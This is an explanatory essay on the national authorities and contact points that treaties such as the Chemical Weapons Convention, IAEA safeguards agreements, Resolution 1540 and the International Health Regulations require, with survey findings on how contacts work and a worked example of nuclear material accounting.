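# National Authorities and Points of Contact as a Minimum Condition of Treaty Membership

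## What treaties ask a state to name

In treaty law, a national authority is a government office responsible for an international treaty. It oversees the treaty's rules at home and deals with the treaty body, the international organisation or committee that runs the treaty. It may be a ministry, a regulator or a single official. Governments that join treaties on chemical weapons, nuclear material, epidemics or hazardous chemicals usually have to name one. A state that has joined a treaty and must keep its rules is called a state party.

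The best-known version of the requirement is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997 and has its own treaty body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Article VII(4), in the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, obliges every state party to "designate or establish a National Authority" as its "national focal point for effective liaison" with the OPCW and the governments of the other members. The state must also "notify the Organization of its National Authority" when the Convention enters into force for it. The paragraph has fifty-eight words, and most of the later argument about national authorities is about what it leaves out.

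### Article VII(4), word by word

"Designate or establish" means that a state may give the job to an existing department or create a new body, according to the OPCW's *Model Decree on the Establishment of a National Authority* (2008). States have "the widest discretion" over the office's size, structure, composition and mandate. For a country with no chemical weapons and little chemical industry, one or two people inside an existing ministry can be enough, according to the OPCW's web page on national implementation. The duty still applies to even the smallest countries, because the paragraph binds "each State Party".

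A "national focal point for effective liaison" is a single office that the OPCW and other governments can write to and that replies to them. Diplomats use "focal point" and "point of contact" more or less interchangeably for a named person or office that passes messages between a state and a treaty body, whether or not it has any power at home. The phrase does not authorize the office to enter a factory, demand a company's records or fine anybody.

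Those powers have to come from implementing legislation, the domestic law that makes a treaty's duties binding on people and companies inside the state. Paragraph 1 of Article VII requires the state to prohibit banned activities on its territory, enact penal law against them, and extend that law to its own nationals abroad. Paragraph 5 requires it to tell the OPCW what measures it has taken. These duties fall on the state party as a whole, and neither paragraph mentions the National Authority. So a government can comply fully with paragraph 4, with a named official and a working e-mail address, and still be in breach of paragraph 1 because making a nerve agent is not yet a crime under its law.

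A wider reading has some support. Under the paragraph, the state names its office "in order to fulfil its obligations under this Convention", and those obligations go well beyond correspondence. The OPCW leans toward this reading. Its model decree describes the National Authority as the national data collection point and "the facilitator of national implementation" as well as the focal point. It lists eleven functions, including preparing declarations (formal reports to the treaty body on relevant chemicals, sites and activities), licensing facilities, helping OPCW inspectors and enforcing compliance. But the decree assigns these functions to the state party, with the National Authority taking part "to a greater or lesser extent". The decree is also only a suggested draft. A government may copy or leave out its power to require information from any person or company, and its powers, given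 in square brackets, to issue licences and send out national inspectors.

The OPCW's later guidance, the *National Implementation Framework* (2019), is more open about the gap. It acknowledges that the Convention does not prescribe how a state should set up its National Authority or how the office should be structured. It then advises that National Authorities need adequate money, staff and knowledge to coordinate the other agencies involved. A disclaimer at the front says that the Convention and the decisions of the OPCW's governing organs are the primary legal sources. The narrow reading fits the treaty text better, but the wide one fairly describes what a state will need in practice to keep its other promises.

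The same document lists the seven "initial measures", the minimum set of legislative measures that the OPCW deems necessary even for a state party with no chemical weapons and no declarable chemical plant. They are:

- definitions that match the Convention's;
- a control regime for scheduled and toxic chemicals, with reporting on transfers of the scheduled ones;
- prohibitions;
- penalties;
- extension of the penal law to nationals abroad;
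- a legal basis for further regulations;
- the establishment of a National Authority.

Naming the office, then, is one item in seven, and the other six are law.

The lightest duty in Article VII(4) is to notify the OPCW which office the state has chosen. The paragraph gives the OPCW no right to approve the choice, inspect the office or reject the notice as inadequate.

### Entry test and membership duty

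Calling a national authority a "condition of membership" can mean that it is an entry test or that it is a membership duty. A state must pass an entry test before it may join, and someone already inside the treaty judges the result. A membership duty begins once the state has joined, so a state that neglects it is still a member but is in breach.

Some international bodies have entry tests. Article 4 of the United Nations Charter opens membership to states that the organisation judges able and willing to carry out the Charter's obligations. To join the European Union, a country must satisfy the existing members that its administration can apply EU law, and candidates have spent years building regulators for that purpose.

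The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such test, and no committee reviews a state's laws or ministries before it accedes. According to the *Article XX Accession* page of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a state that did not sign before the treaty entered into force may accede "at any time thereafter". According to the same site's *Article XXI Entry into Force* page, the Convention takes effect for such a state on the 30th day after it deposits its instrument, the formal document of ratification or accession.

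According to the entry *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, Angola acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 16 September 2015, and the Convention entered into force for it on 16 October. Angola's notice naming its National Authority was due that day. Its opening declarations were due within the next 30 days, by mid-November, under the Article III time limit as summarised on the OPCW's *Article I* page. *National Implementation Measures*, VERTIC's guidance for governments on putting the Convention into national law, likewise dates the obligation to implement from when a state ratifies or accedes.

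A state that deposits its instrument without naming a National Authority still becomes a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention on the 30th day after the deposit, with the same rights and duties as the others. Under Article VIII, it cannot be deprived of its membership of the OPCW, although other provisions allow the member states to suspend some of its rights. The notice naming the National Authority is due when the Convention enters into force for the state and is hard to send unless the government has already chosen an office, so a careful government will settle this before depositing its instrument.

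The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) obliges each party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. That agreement in turn obliges the state to run a national system of accounting for nuclear material. States take on both duties after joining and can be very late in meeting them. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports that 184 of the 188 states without nuclear arms had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force at the end of 2024. The four without one were Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. South Sudan has not joined the NPT, but the other three joined in the 1980s or earlier. If the treaty had made a safeguards agreement a condition of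 entry, those three would have been kept out for all that time.

Whether a test of administrative competence would have been better depends on what one wants from the treaty. A weapons ban is incomplete as long as any state stays outside it, and a test would tend to exclude poor states with understaffed civil services, which stand to gain most from the treaty body's training and legal help. But a treaty body has most influence over a government before admitting it, and a treaty without a test ends up with some members in name only. The EU can impose a test because candidates badly want the benefits of membership. Where membership brings mostly obligations, a test would mainly give reluctant governments a reason to stay out.

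### Seven instruments compared

The duty to name an office takes different forms elsewhere, and in some instruments it is barely a duty at all.

For nuclear material, the model text is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Paragraph 7 requires the state to "establish and maintain a system of accounting for and control of all nuclear material" under safeguards. Under the model text, this system, known as the SSAC (state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material), should be able to measure material, take physical inventories, keep records and report to the IAEA. An office is only implied, because somebody has to run the system. The IAEA's *Overview of Safeguards Requirements for States with Limited Nuclear Material and Activities* (2011) accordingly defines the SSAC as the "State authority, office or persons formally designated"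 to keep track of nuclear material and deal with outside bodies. Every state with a comprehensive agreement needs an SSAC, including states with a small quantities protocol, which suspends many safeguards procedures for a state with little or no nuclear material.

Security Council Resolution 1540, of 2004, obliges all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. Later resolutions asked states to name points of contact, in language that grew weaker. According to the Stimson Center (2022), a 2008 resolution "calls upon" states to give the Council's 1540 Committee a point of contact by 25 June that year, a 2011 resolution repeats the call with a date of 31 August, and a 2016 resolution "encourages" states that have still not done so, with no date. The latest renewal of the committee's mandate, Resolution 2663, runs to November 2032.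 *Security Council Extends Mandate of Committee Monitoring Nuclear, Biological, Chemical Weapons* (United Nations, 2022) reports that the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the Charter, its strongest legal footing. However, the resolution only encourages states to name a point of contact (Security Council Report, *Non-Proliferation*, 2022), so that clause is not binding.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is older and less detailed. Article IV requires each state to take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent biological weapons within its territory, but does not mention a national office. A working group of member states has been trying to strengthen the treaty. *National implementation at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025) reports that the draft text the group was considering in August 2025 only encouraged states to set up national contact points. More states have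 nonetheless appointed them in recent years.

The remaining three instruments cover other fields. The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, govern how states report and respond to outbreaks that may cross borders. The Rotterdam Convention governs trade in certain hazardous chemicals and pesticides. The EU AI Act is a regulation that binds the Union's member states and is backed by a court and a civil service, so it is not a treaty of the same kind. The table includes it because it is the most developed rule on naming national authorities for artificial intelligence.

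| Instrument | What the state must name | Binding? | By when | Resources, powers or independence in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Art. VII(4) | A National Authority | Yes | When the Convention enters into force for the state | None of them |
| IAEA comprehensive safeguards agreements, model paras 7, 32 and 81 | A system (the SSAC); an office only by implication | Yes, through each state's own agreement | No separate date; the initial report is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force | Independence of operators from the system affects how often the IAEA inspects; each side generally pays its own costs; no powers |
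| Resolution 1540 and later resolutions | A point of contact | No | Dates in 2008 and 2011; none since | The 2016 text urges the 1540 Committee to help build the capacity of contact points |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Art. IV | Nothing; contact points appear only in later, non-binding texts | No | No date | None of them |
| International Health Regulations, Art. 4 | A National IHR Focal Point and, under the 2024 amendments, a National IHR Authority | Yes | No date in the article; the duty starts with entry into force for the state | WHO must be able to reach the Focal Point at all times; the Authority coordinates implementation; nothing on budget or independence |
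| Rotterdam Convention, Art. 4 | One or more national authorities | Yes | No later than entry into force for the state | The state must seek to ensure sufficient resources; authority to act for the state in administrative functions; nothing on independence |
| EU AI Act, Art. 70 | At least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority, with a single point of contact | Yes, for EU member states | 2 August 2025 | All three |

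Most of the binding texts require a state to have an office but leave its capacity to the state. Rotterdam is a partial exception because it requires governments to seek to ensure sufficient resources, though a government that tries and fails has arguably complied. The IAEA model sets no minimum budget or staff, but the IAEA must consider how well the national system works when it decides how much routine inspection a country gets. One criterion is whether the people who check an activity are functionally independent of those who run it. A weak system can therefore lead to more inspection, but it doesn't put the state's membership in doubt.

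### Why the question arises for AI

No international AI agency exists, though several people have proposed one. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need something like the IAEA, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he was favourable to the idea of an agency inspired by it. Neither described what member states would have to set up at home. The IAEA deals with governments, which collect figures on nuclear material from the companies and laboratories that hold it. An AI agency built the same way would need an office in each member state to collect information from frontier AI developers (the companies and laboratories that train the most capable systems) and pass it on. The closest thing to such a rule in a treaty so far is Article 26 of the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024.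 It requires parties to establish or designate oversight mechanisms with independence, powers and resources, but there is no inspecting agency above them.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed something closer to an entry test, also in 2023. An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions for their oversight of civilian AI, and participating states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. A government with a named contact but no working regulator could expect to fail certification and lose trade, even though it would comply with a rule like Article VII(4).

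## Passing messages between a state and a treaty body

A government that wants to do the minimum can name one official, send in an e-mail address and do nothing more. Resolution 1540 leaves room for this, because the Security Council has repeatedly asked for a point of contact without ever setting out what that person should do. The resolution is not a treaty, but the 1540 Committee, on which all the Council's members sit, does much of the work of a treaty body. It collects reports from governments, records what they have done, and tries to find help for those that ask. A small Group of Experts and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) assist it.

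### One request, out and back

The Committee keeps a table, called a matrix, of each UN member's laws and controls under the resolution. It is updating the matrices for a comprehensive review of the resolution in 2027. According to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter for the officials who carry out the resolution, states had until the end of May 2026 to send new information. When a request like this arrives from New York, the state's contact has to pass it to the ministries that have the answers and send their replies back.

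A letter sent to a listed contact may reach nobody. *1540 Points of Contact (POCs)* (Gahlaut, 2022) reports that when the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, tried to write to every listed contact in 2021, it found that 18 of the 123 states on the list had given incomplete details, sometimes only an official's name or only a telephone number. Complete details also go out of date, because diplomats change jobs every few years. Singapore and Qatar each updated their contacts twice in 2025, according to *What's New?* (2025), the 1540 Committee's log of changes to its website. The lists also contain mistakes. UNODA's June 2026 newsletter gives the same official, in the same post, as the contact for both Montenegro and Argentina, so one of the entries must be wrong.

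Even if the letter arrives, the contact usually has to get the answers from other parts of government. Most of the contacts in that newsletter are diplomats, while the health ministry has the answers on dangerous pathogens, the nuclear regulator on radioactive material, customs on border controls, and the justice ministry on the criminal code. When Costa Rica held a workshop in April 2026 on its national plan for carrying out the resolution, its foreign ministry brought together more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions. Writing a plan is a bigger job than updating a table, but it involves largely the same laws and offices. The contact can write to all of these offices, but Resolution 1540 does not entitle the contact to a reply.

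Somebody then has to approve the answer. Nearly 45% of the contacts in Gahlaut's survey found it difficult or very difficult to prepare written documents for the Committee, and the questionnaire linked "difficult" to needing permission or consultation that took time and effort. Many states name several people or agencies, and 39% of respondents said they were part of a group that shared the work. Sharing makes it more likely that somebody will answer the telephone, but it can also leave nobody responsible for replying promptly, especially if everyone on the list has to agree on the wording.

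Even a prompt reply may be hard to use. Specialists outside government who have tried to check the Committee's tables found laws that were not available in any UN language, general customs or criminal codes with no clear bearing on weapons materials, and rules on "dangerous goods" that did not list the goods. When governments do not reply, the Committee's experts can use official information that is already public. They increasingly had to do this when they revised the tables between 2014 and 2016, according to the 1540 Committee (2016). By April 2016 the Committee had received 427 national reports, 331 of which dated from 2004 to 2008. Using public information works well for countries that publish their laws in a widely read language, but it cannot show whether anyone enforces those laws.

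Delays can also begin in New York. In March 2026 the United States, as Council president, had to give the Committee's annual briefing because the Council had not yet appointed a chair. A British diplomat who works on the Committee told UNODA that its 2026 programme had to allow for vacancies in the Group of Experts and for slower translation after UN staff cuts.

### A job without a description

The 1540 contact had a fairly clear purpose at first. The Council asked for a point of contact "for assistance", meaning someone through whom a government could ask for or offer help with money, equipment or legal drafting. In 2016 it dropped those two words and asked for a contact for the resolution as a whole, which covers far more than assistance, but it did not list the contact's tasks.

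Officials have therefore worked out the job for themselves, and Gahlaut places the results between two extremes. A "Post Office" forwards requests from abroad to the right agency at home and sends the answers back. A "Hub" coordinates everything the country does under the resolution, so it knows which agencies are behind and can press them. She bases the contrast on anecdotal research, so nobody knows how many contacts fall near each end. The newsletter entries give some idea of the range. Montenegro's contact is also secretary of its national coordination body on weapons of mass destruction, and so is close to being a Hub. Haiti's is a first secretary at its mission in New York who also covers the Security Council and one of the General Assembly's main committees, and who probably can't do much more than forward requests and replies.

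The number of states with a contact has grown steadily, from 123 in August 2020 to 134 a year later. By March 2022 the 1540 Committee was reporting 136, and its *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) gave a figure of 156 for November 2025. The latest count, which UNODA takes from the Council briefing of March 2026, is 157 of the UN's 193 members. UNODA's newsletter also lists first-time submissions for the following quarter, so the total has probably risen a little since. Growth has slowed as the list has filled up. Of the 20 states that submitted new details between January and mid-November 2025, only one was naming a contact for the first time.

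The number of states with a point of contact is a poor measure of whether governments are communicating with the Committee. By November 2025, 185 states had sent it at least one report on their implementation of the resolution, 29 more than had a contact. At least 29 governments had therefore reported by some other route, presumably in many cases through their missions in New York. A contact can still be useful, because a single report sent in 2005 is very different from a working line of communication.

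The only detailed evidence on what contacts do is Gahlaut's survey. The Stimson Center e-mailed it three times between March and June 2021 to every person and office listed for 105 states, after excluding 18 other states whose contact details were incomplete. The anonymous survey was available in several languages until the end of July and drew 34 responses. Shares are based on the number of respondents who answered each question, often fewer than 34.

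| What the contacts reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Spent less than 10% of their working time on the role | almost 55% |
| Had held the role for more than four years | 34% |
| Had no briefing on the resolution when they started | 52% |
| Had no guidance on what the role includes and excludes | 61% |
| Had never taken part in an inter-agency group on the resolution | 33% |
| Had never heard from the 1540 Committee | 23% |
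| Had never heard from its Group of Experts | 52% |
| Had not used UNODA's training for contacts | 67% |

Of the contacts who started without a briefing, 73% never got one, so nearly four in ten contacts overall had been doing the job without one.

These figures are rough, because each question drew about 30 answers and one person's reply moves the result by roughly three percentage points. The 34 responses cover at most a third of the states the Stimson Center wrote to, since two colleagues from one country could both have answered. Gahlaut reports no replies from South Asia, East Asia or North Africa, but a comment in her appendix asks for events that Cambodian representatives can attend, so the regional tally may be slightly off. More respondents had managed an inter-agency group (71%) than had taken part in one (67%), which suggests that people read the questions differently. The most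 likely bias is toward overly favorable results. Gahlaut assumes that officials who answered take the job more seriously than those who did not, and if she is right, the typical contact gets less preparation than the table suggests.

However, 65% of contacts who had received no guidance said that the lack of it had not affected their work. Gahlaut suggests that they may have already known the subject, played a very limited part in it, or rated their own work generously. Several respondents had long experience of the resolution, and two-thirds had more than ten years in government. But someone who only forwards messages needs hardly any guidance, so the answer is also what one would expect from a list full of Post Offices. The survey cannot separate these explanations because it did not collect the ministries' or the Committee's views of the service.

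The record on assistance, the contact's original purpose, is poor. By April 2016, 59 states and two regional organisations had asked for help through the 1540 Committee, and nine of the 47 states registered as willing to provide it had responded to a request. The Committee admitted that there were very few cases in which a response dealt with the specific request and help followed. It partly blamed the requests, many of which were too vague or technically too weak for a donor to act on, and said that few states had used the form it had drawn up in 2007 to help them make requests.

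Stimson collected comments from both sides of this exchange. One respondent, from a country that gives a lot of assistance, had sent the Committee detailed feedback on inadequate requests for years and never received a reply. Another complained that donors asked for more details, received them, and then sent no help. Both accounts could be accurate. A better-briefed contact might write a better request, but could not make a donor fund it or make the Committee reply to feedback. The Committee approved a faster procedure for handling requests in November 2024, and had received five new requests in 2025 by the time of the chair's November briefing.

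### Contact points for biological weapons

At their 2006 review conference, members of the Biological Weapons Convention decided that each state should designate a national contact point to coordinate implementation at home and communicate with other members and international organisations. The contact point would also help with information on efforts to bring more states into the treaty, and prepare the state's confidence-building measures, the information on laboratories, outbreaks and similar matters that members exchange each year.

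That sounds much closer to a Hub than to a Post Office. But it came from a conference decision that added no treaty duty, and the Convention has no organisation like the OPCW to press governments that ignore it. Ten years later, 110 of the 178 parties had told the treaty's small support unit in Geneva who their contact point was. Jean Pascal Zanders, a specialist in chemical and biological disarmament, gives that count in *Non-proliferation assistance* (Arms Control Law, 2016) and compares it with the Chemical Weapons Convention, where all but four of 192 parties had a National Authority. The chemical treaty has both a binding duty and a staffed organisation, so the comparison cannot show which matters more. Zanders notes that reaching that number took many years of intensive effort, which suggests that the duty alone would not have been enough.

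He also saw the effects of having no contact point in 2016, when he was preparing four regional workshops on behalf of the support unit. If a state had not named a contact, every question had to go through its diplomatic mission in Geneva until somebody identified an official at home, which seriously complicated communication. This suggests that simply having a named contact saves time. The delay is a nuisance when sending workshop invitations, but it could be much more serious during a suspicious outbreak.

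More recent reporting contains no total as precise as the 2016 figure. CBW Events noted the recent rise without giving a number, and reported clear benefits from regular workshops for contact points. Some states are still updating their lists. At a workshop on the Convention that Liberia held in Monrovia in April 2026, UNODA's coordinator for Resolution 1540 in Africa discussed updating the country's points of contact and its 2013 national report under that resolution.

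Even a contact point that answers every letter promptly can only pass on what some part of the government already knows. According to CBW Events, investigations into illicit trading networks have shown that a country can host companies that contribute to weapons programmes without its authorities knowing.

### How senior, and how many

Zanders took up the subject of contacts after a one-day seminar in Addis Ababa in December 2016, organised by the African Union and the Institute for Security Studies, a South African think tank. About 40 people attended, many of them from organisations running assistance programmes in Africa. Many speakers wanted each country to have a national focal point, and Zanders began to wonder how many focal points one government was expected to provide.

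A participant raised the question of rank, since a focal point who is too senior will be hard for outsiders to reach, and one who is too junior will have little influence on what the country does. Governments have made very different choices. In the June 2026 newsletter, Albania's 1540 contact is a desk officer and the Marshall Islands' is the Secretary of its foreign ministry. Gahlaut suggests that replies are slow partly because senior officials have other things to do.

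Some governments list both senior officials and lower-ranking staff as contacts. Costa Rica lists an ambassador who is deputy head of foreign policy, along with two officers from the relevant department. The Marshall Islands asks that messages to the Secretary be copied to five other people, including two junior foreign service officers. Listing both ranks probably works better than listing one person, provided everyone listed knows who drafts the reply. It also requires more staff, which not every foreign ministry has.

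Zanders's other worry is the number of separate contacts. A small state could need six, one each for chemical weapons, nuclear accounts, Resolution 1540, biological weapons, health emergencies and trade in hazardous chemicals. Requests also come from outside the field of unconventional weapons. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), for example, encourages states to keep the office informed of their focal points for the UN's register of conventional arms, to which 75 states reported in 2025. Each request is reasonable and takes an official an afternoon to satisfy, but the same few people have to handle the questionnaires, annual reports and training invitations that follow.

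Most officials from the organisations at the seminar did not think this was a serious problem. They argued that their programmes dealt with different weapons, had different mandates, and operated at different levels of government, so they needed to talk to different people. They were partly right, since an expert on customs codes is of little use to someone with a question about laboratory safety. But Zanders suspected that some of them used "national focal point" to mean a useful person inside the country, while he, like the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention, meant an office that speaks for the country. A government can have many useful contacts without much harm, but if it has several offices that speak for the country, none of them may be able to give an answer for the state.

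He concluded that donors, by each running a separate programme with its own counterpart, might be breaking up the administrations they were trying to strengthen. In Arms Control Law, he proposed that they instead insist on one integrated focal point involving all the relevant departments and covering all disarmament and non-proliferation policy. Gahlaut's milder recommendation is to keep the separate contacts, introduce them to one another, and connect the 1540 contact to any national commission on such weapons. Qatar has gone further by naming its National Committee for the Prohibition of Weapons as its 1540 contact, together with a diplomat in New York.

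Zanders relies on one seminar and his own experience, and he says he may have misunderstood some of the speakers. The duplication he described persists, however. In February 2026 organisations working on Resolution 1540 in Latin America and the Caribbean met in Washington, partly to reduce duplication, and UNODA held meetings on joint programmes in March and May. But in a very small administration, an integrated office may be one overworked person with six roles, and when that person leaves, the state loses all six points of contact at once. A shared mailbox and a deputy are probably the practical remedy. Both cost little, but none of these instruments requires them.

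### A health desk that must always answer

The International Health Regulations require more of a contact than Resolution 1540 or the biological weapons treaty. WHO must be able to reach the National IHR Focal Point at all times, so a state has to pay for a duty rota that covers day and night, and one official with an e-mail account is not enough. The contact must always be reachable because the Regulations set short deadlines. A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event on its territory may be a public health emergency of international concern. If WHO hears of an outbreak from another source and asks the state about it, the state must send a first reply or an acknowledgement within 24 hours.

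Under Article 4, the Focal Point also passes information to the parts of its own government responsible for disease surveillance, border posts, hospitals and other services, and combines their information for WHO. Unlike the 1540 contact, then, the health contact has, on paper, a defined role, a deadline, and a reason for other departments to expect its calls.

Corina Packer and colleagues (2021) tested how this worked in *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences in carrying out their functions*. With WHO's cooperation, they invited all 196 states parties to take part in October and November 2019, just before COVID-19 appeared. Representatives of 121 Focal Points answered, 105 of them in full, for a response rate of 62%. That is roughly double the rate of the 1540 survey, so the results carry more weight, though they too rest on what officials said about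 their own offices.

Most respondents knew how to notify WHO of a possible emergency and believed they had the expertise to do their job. They had trouble with ministries that did not cooperate or were hard to reach, poor information systems, shortcomings in WHO's own guidance, and a lack of authority to report. The lack of authority is the central problem, because a Focal Point that needs a minister's approval before it can tell WHO about an outbreak may miss the 24-hour limit even if it knows about the event and the rules. Although the health contacts were generally better prepared than the 1540 contacts, who had too little briefing, they had too little authority.

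In 2021 the expert committee that reviewed how the International Health Regulations (IHR) had worked during the COVID-19 pandemic recommended that governments define the Focal Point's mandate in law and give it the resources and seniority to deal with other departments. In June 2024 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, instead adopted amendments that add a National IHR Authority to coordinate within each state and keep the Focal Point as the channel to WHO. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for states that did not reject them.

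The older text asked states to designate the Focal Point and, separately, the "authorities" responsible for health measures. In a federal state, or one where the agriculture ministry deals with animal disease and the transport ministry runs the airports, that could mean a dozen offices, with none responsible for the whole. The Focal Point was the obvious office to take overall responsibility, but the survey suggests that it often could not. Dividing the work makes some sense, because the office that must reply to WHO at any hour needs a duty officer and permission to speak, while the office that must persuade the finance ministry to pay for laboratories needs rank. Governments that follow the amendment in this way would also avoid the dilemma put to the Addis Ababa seminar, since the junior office can be easy to reach while the senior one has influence.

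However, the Regulations allow a state to designate either one or two entities for the two roles, so a small health ministry can give both to the same office. It must then decide whether that office should be easy to reach or powerful. The amendments also do not give the Authority any specific power over other ministries. States must adjust their own laws and administrative arrangements as appropriate, and after little more than a year it is too early to judge how many have done more than give an existing office an additional title.

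## Keeping national accounts and making declarations

Besides a point of contact, safeguards agreements with the IAEA require a government to know how much nuclear material the country holds and where it is. The SSAC, the national system that keeps these accounts, is the most developed example of a national office whose records international inspectors rely on.

The idea dates from 1970, when an IAEA committee worked out what safeguards agreements under the NPT should contain. According to an older IAEA article, the committee wanted each country to have a national organisation that would do as much of the groundwork as it could for the international inspectors.

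### What the model agreement requires

Paragraph 7 of the IAEA's 1972 model agreement, INFCIRC/153, requires a state to run a state system of accounting for and control of nuclear material (SSAC). The IAEA must verify the system's findings, partly with its own measurements, and take into account how well the system works technically. Paragraph 31 requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's system and avoid duplicating its work. An inspector therefore works much like an auditor, starting from the state's figures and testing them.

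Paragraph 32 expects the system to do more than measure, count, record and report the material. As far as each country needs it, the system should also:

- estimate how accurate the measurements are;
- investigate differences between what a shipper says it sent and what the receiver measures;
- evaluate any build-up of unmeasured stock and unmeasured losses;
- check that people are following the accounting procedures correctly.

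The state and the IAEA settle the details of accounting and reporting in a technical annex to the safeguards agreement, the Subsidiary Arrangements. A country with one research reactor can therefore run a much simpler system than a country with an enrichment plant. The two parties should try to bring the annex into force within 90 days of the agreement's entry into force.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), first drafted by a former head of South Africa's SSAC, uses "control" in the system's name to mean administrative control over who holds, uses and moves the material, and over the accounting itself. The term does not cover guards and fences. According to the handbook, the state remains responsible for its accounts until the IAEA has verified them and stated that no material has been diverted.

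### From the plant to Vienna

The accounts begin before any nuclear material arrives. The operator of a new plant describes its layout, processes and measuring points, and the state sends this design information to the IAEA. The IAEA uses it to divide the plant into material balance areas, for which the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and determine the stock inside. Smaller areas make it easier to tell where a loss happened, but each extra boundary requires another set of measurements. If the state asks, the IAEA can draw a special area around a commercially sensitive process step.

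For each area the operator keeps accounting records and operating records. The accounting records identify every batch, with its measurements, the date of each movement, and the area it came from or went to. They track uranium, thorium and plutonium separately. The operating records show how the operator arrived at the figures, including the calibration of tanks and the estimated measurement errors. The state must ensure that operators make both kinds of record and retain them for at least five years.

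The state sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material, then an inventory change report within 30 days of the end of any month in which a change happened. That deadline binds the state, so the national office has to set its operators an earlier one if it wants time to check the figures and ask about anything odd. Every six months the IAEA sends back its own running total for each area, compiled from the state's reports. If the state has left out a shipment or reported it twice, this total should differ from the state's own records.

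From time to time the operator has to take a physical inventory. Staff measure or sample everything in the area and list it batch by batch. The state then has 30 days to send a material balance report, which compares this inventory with the stock shown in the books. If the state believes that it may have lost more material than an agreed limit allows, or that a change to the containment has made theft possible, it must tell the IAEA without delay.

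### A balance with numbers

The gap between the books and the physical count is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = beginning inventory + additions − removals − ending inventory

Take an invented plant that makes reactor fuel containing plutonium. Its report for one year, laid out in the order that the model agreement prescribes, might look like this:

| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
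| Beginning physical inventory | 120.0 |
| Increases (receipts, at the supplier's figures) | +310.0 |
| Decreases (fuel shipped and measured waste) | −297.0 |
| Ending book inventory | 133.0 |
| Shipper/receiver difference | −0.4 |
| Adjusted ending book inventory | 132.6 |
| Ending physical inventory | 130.8 |
| Material unaccounted for | 1.8 |

The supplier's paperwork listed receipts of 310.0 kg, but the plant measured 309.6 kg, so the report corrects the books by 0.4 kg. The equation is then 120.0 + 309.6 − 297.0 − 130.8 = 1.8 kg.

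The unaccounted-for 1.8 kg may have been stolen, but it may also be powder stuck in pipes and filters or the result of imperfect measurement. The IAEA's handbook compares nuclear accounting with financial accounting but says there are vast differences. An obvious one is measurement error. Because plutonium can't be measured as exactly as money can be counted, even honestly kept plutonium accounts almost never balance to zero.

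Suppose that the standard error (the typical size of the measurement error) is 0.5 kg for the beginning inventory, 0.9 kg for receipts, 0.9 kg for removals and 0.6 kg for the ending inventory. If the four errors are independent, the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(0.25 + 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.36) = √2.23, or about 1.5 kg. The missing 1.8 kg is then 1.2 standard errors from zero. A plant with no loss or diversion would show a gap at least that large about one year in nine.

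Next year's balance would help to explain an apparent loss of plutonium. If the staff had undercounted the ending inventory, the same low figure would become next year's beginning inventory, and the books would probably show a gain of similar size, whereas a theft would not lead to a later gain.

Under the model agreement, safeguards should detect, in good time, the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but the agreement does not specify the amounts. The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. Each is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive.

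In the invented plant, the IAEA could investigate any gap above about 2.5 kg and would raise a false alarm in only 5% of years when nothing was taken. If somebody took 8 kg in a year, the gap would almost certainly exceed that threshold. But the method detects losses less reliably in bigger plants. In a plant ten times the size with the same percentage errors, the standard error would be about 15 kg, and the threshold would have to be about 25 kg to keep false alarms at 5%. The chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg would then be about 13%. Good bookkeeping alone can't protect a very large plant that handles plutonium in bulk, which helps to explain why the model agreement calls containment and surveillance, which use devices such as seals and cameras, important complements to the accounts.

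### How inspectors test the figures

A material balance can also close when the records are false. For example, an operator who removes 8 kg of plutonium and overstates the ending inventory by 8 kg will report no extra material unaccounted for. To catch this, IAEA inspectors compare the state's reports with the operator's records and then measure some of the material themselves. They may also take duplicate samples, check how the operator calibrates its instruments, and put their own seals on containers.

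Inspectors do not have to measure everything, because the model agreement allows random sampling. Suppose a store lists 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and somebody has emptied four. An inspector who measures 20 cans chosen at random has about a 60% chance of finding at least one empty can. With 50 cans the chance is 94%. Seals also save a lot of work, because a can that stays under an intact IAEA seal from one inspection to the next does not normally need a full new measurement.

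The IAEA averaged only about two field verifications per site in 2025. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications that year, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic-language news report, puts the number of sites at more than 1,400. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 sites. Because the number of sites grew between the two years while the number of verifications did not, the quality of the national accounts matters more.

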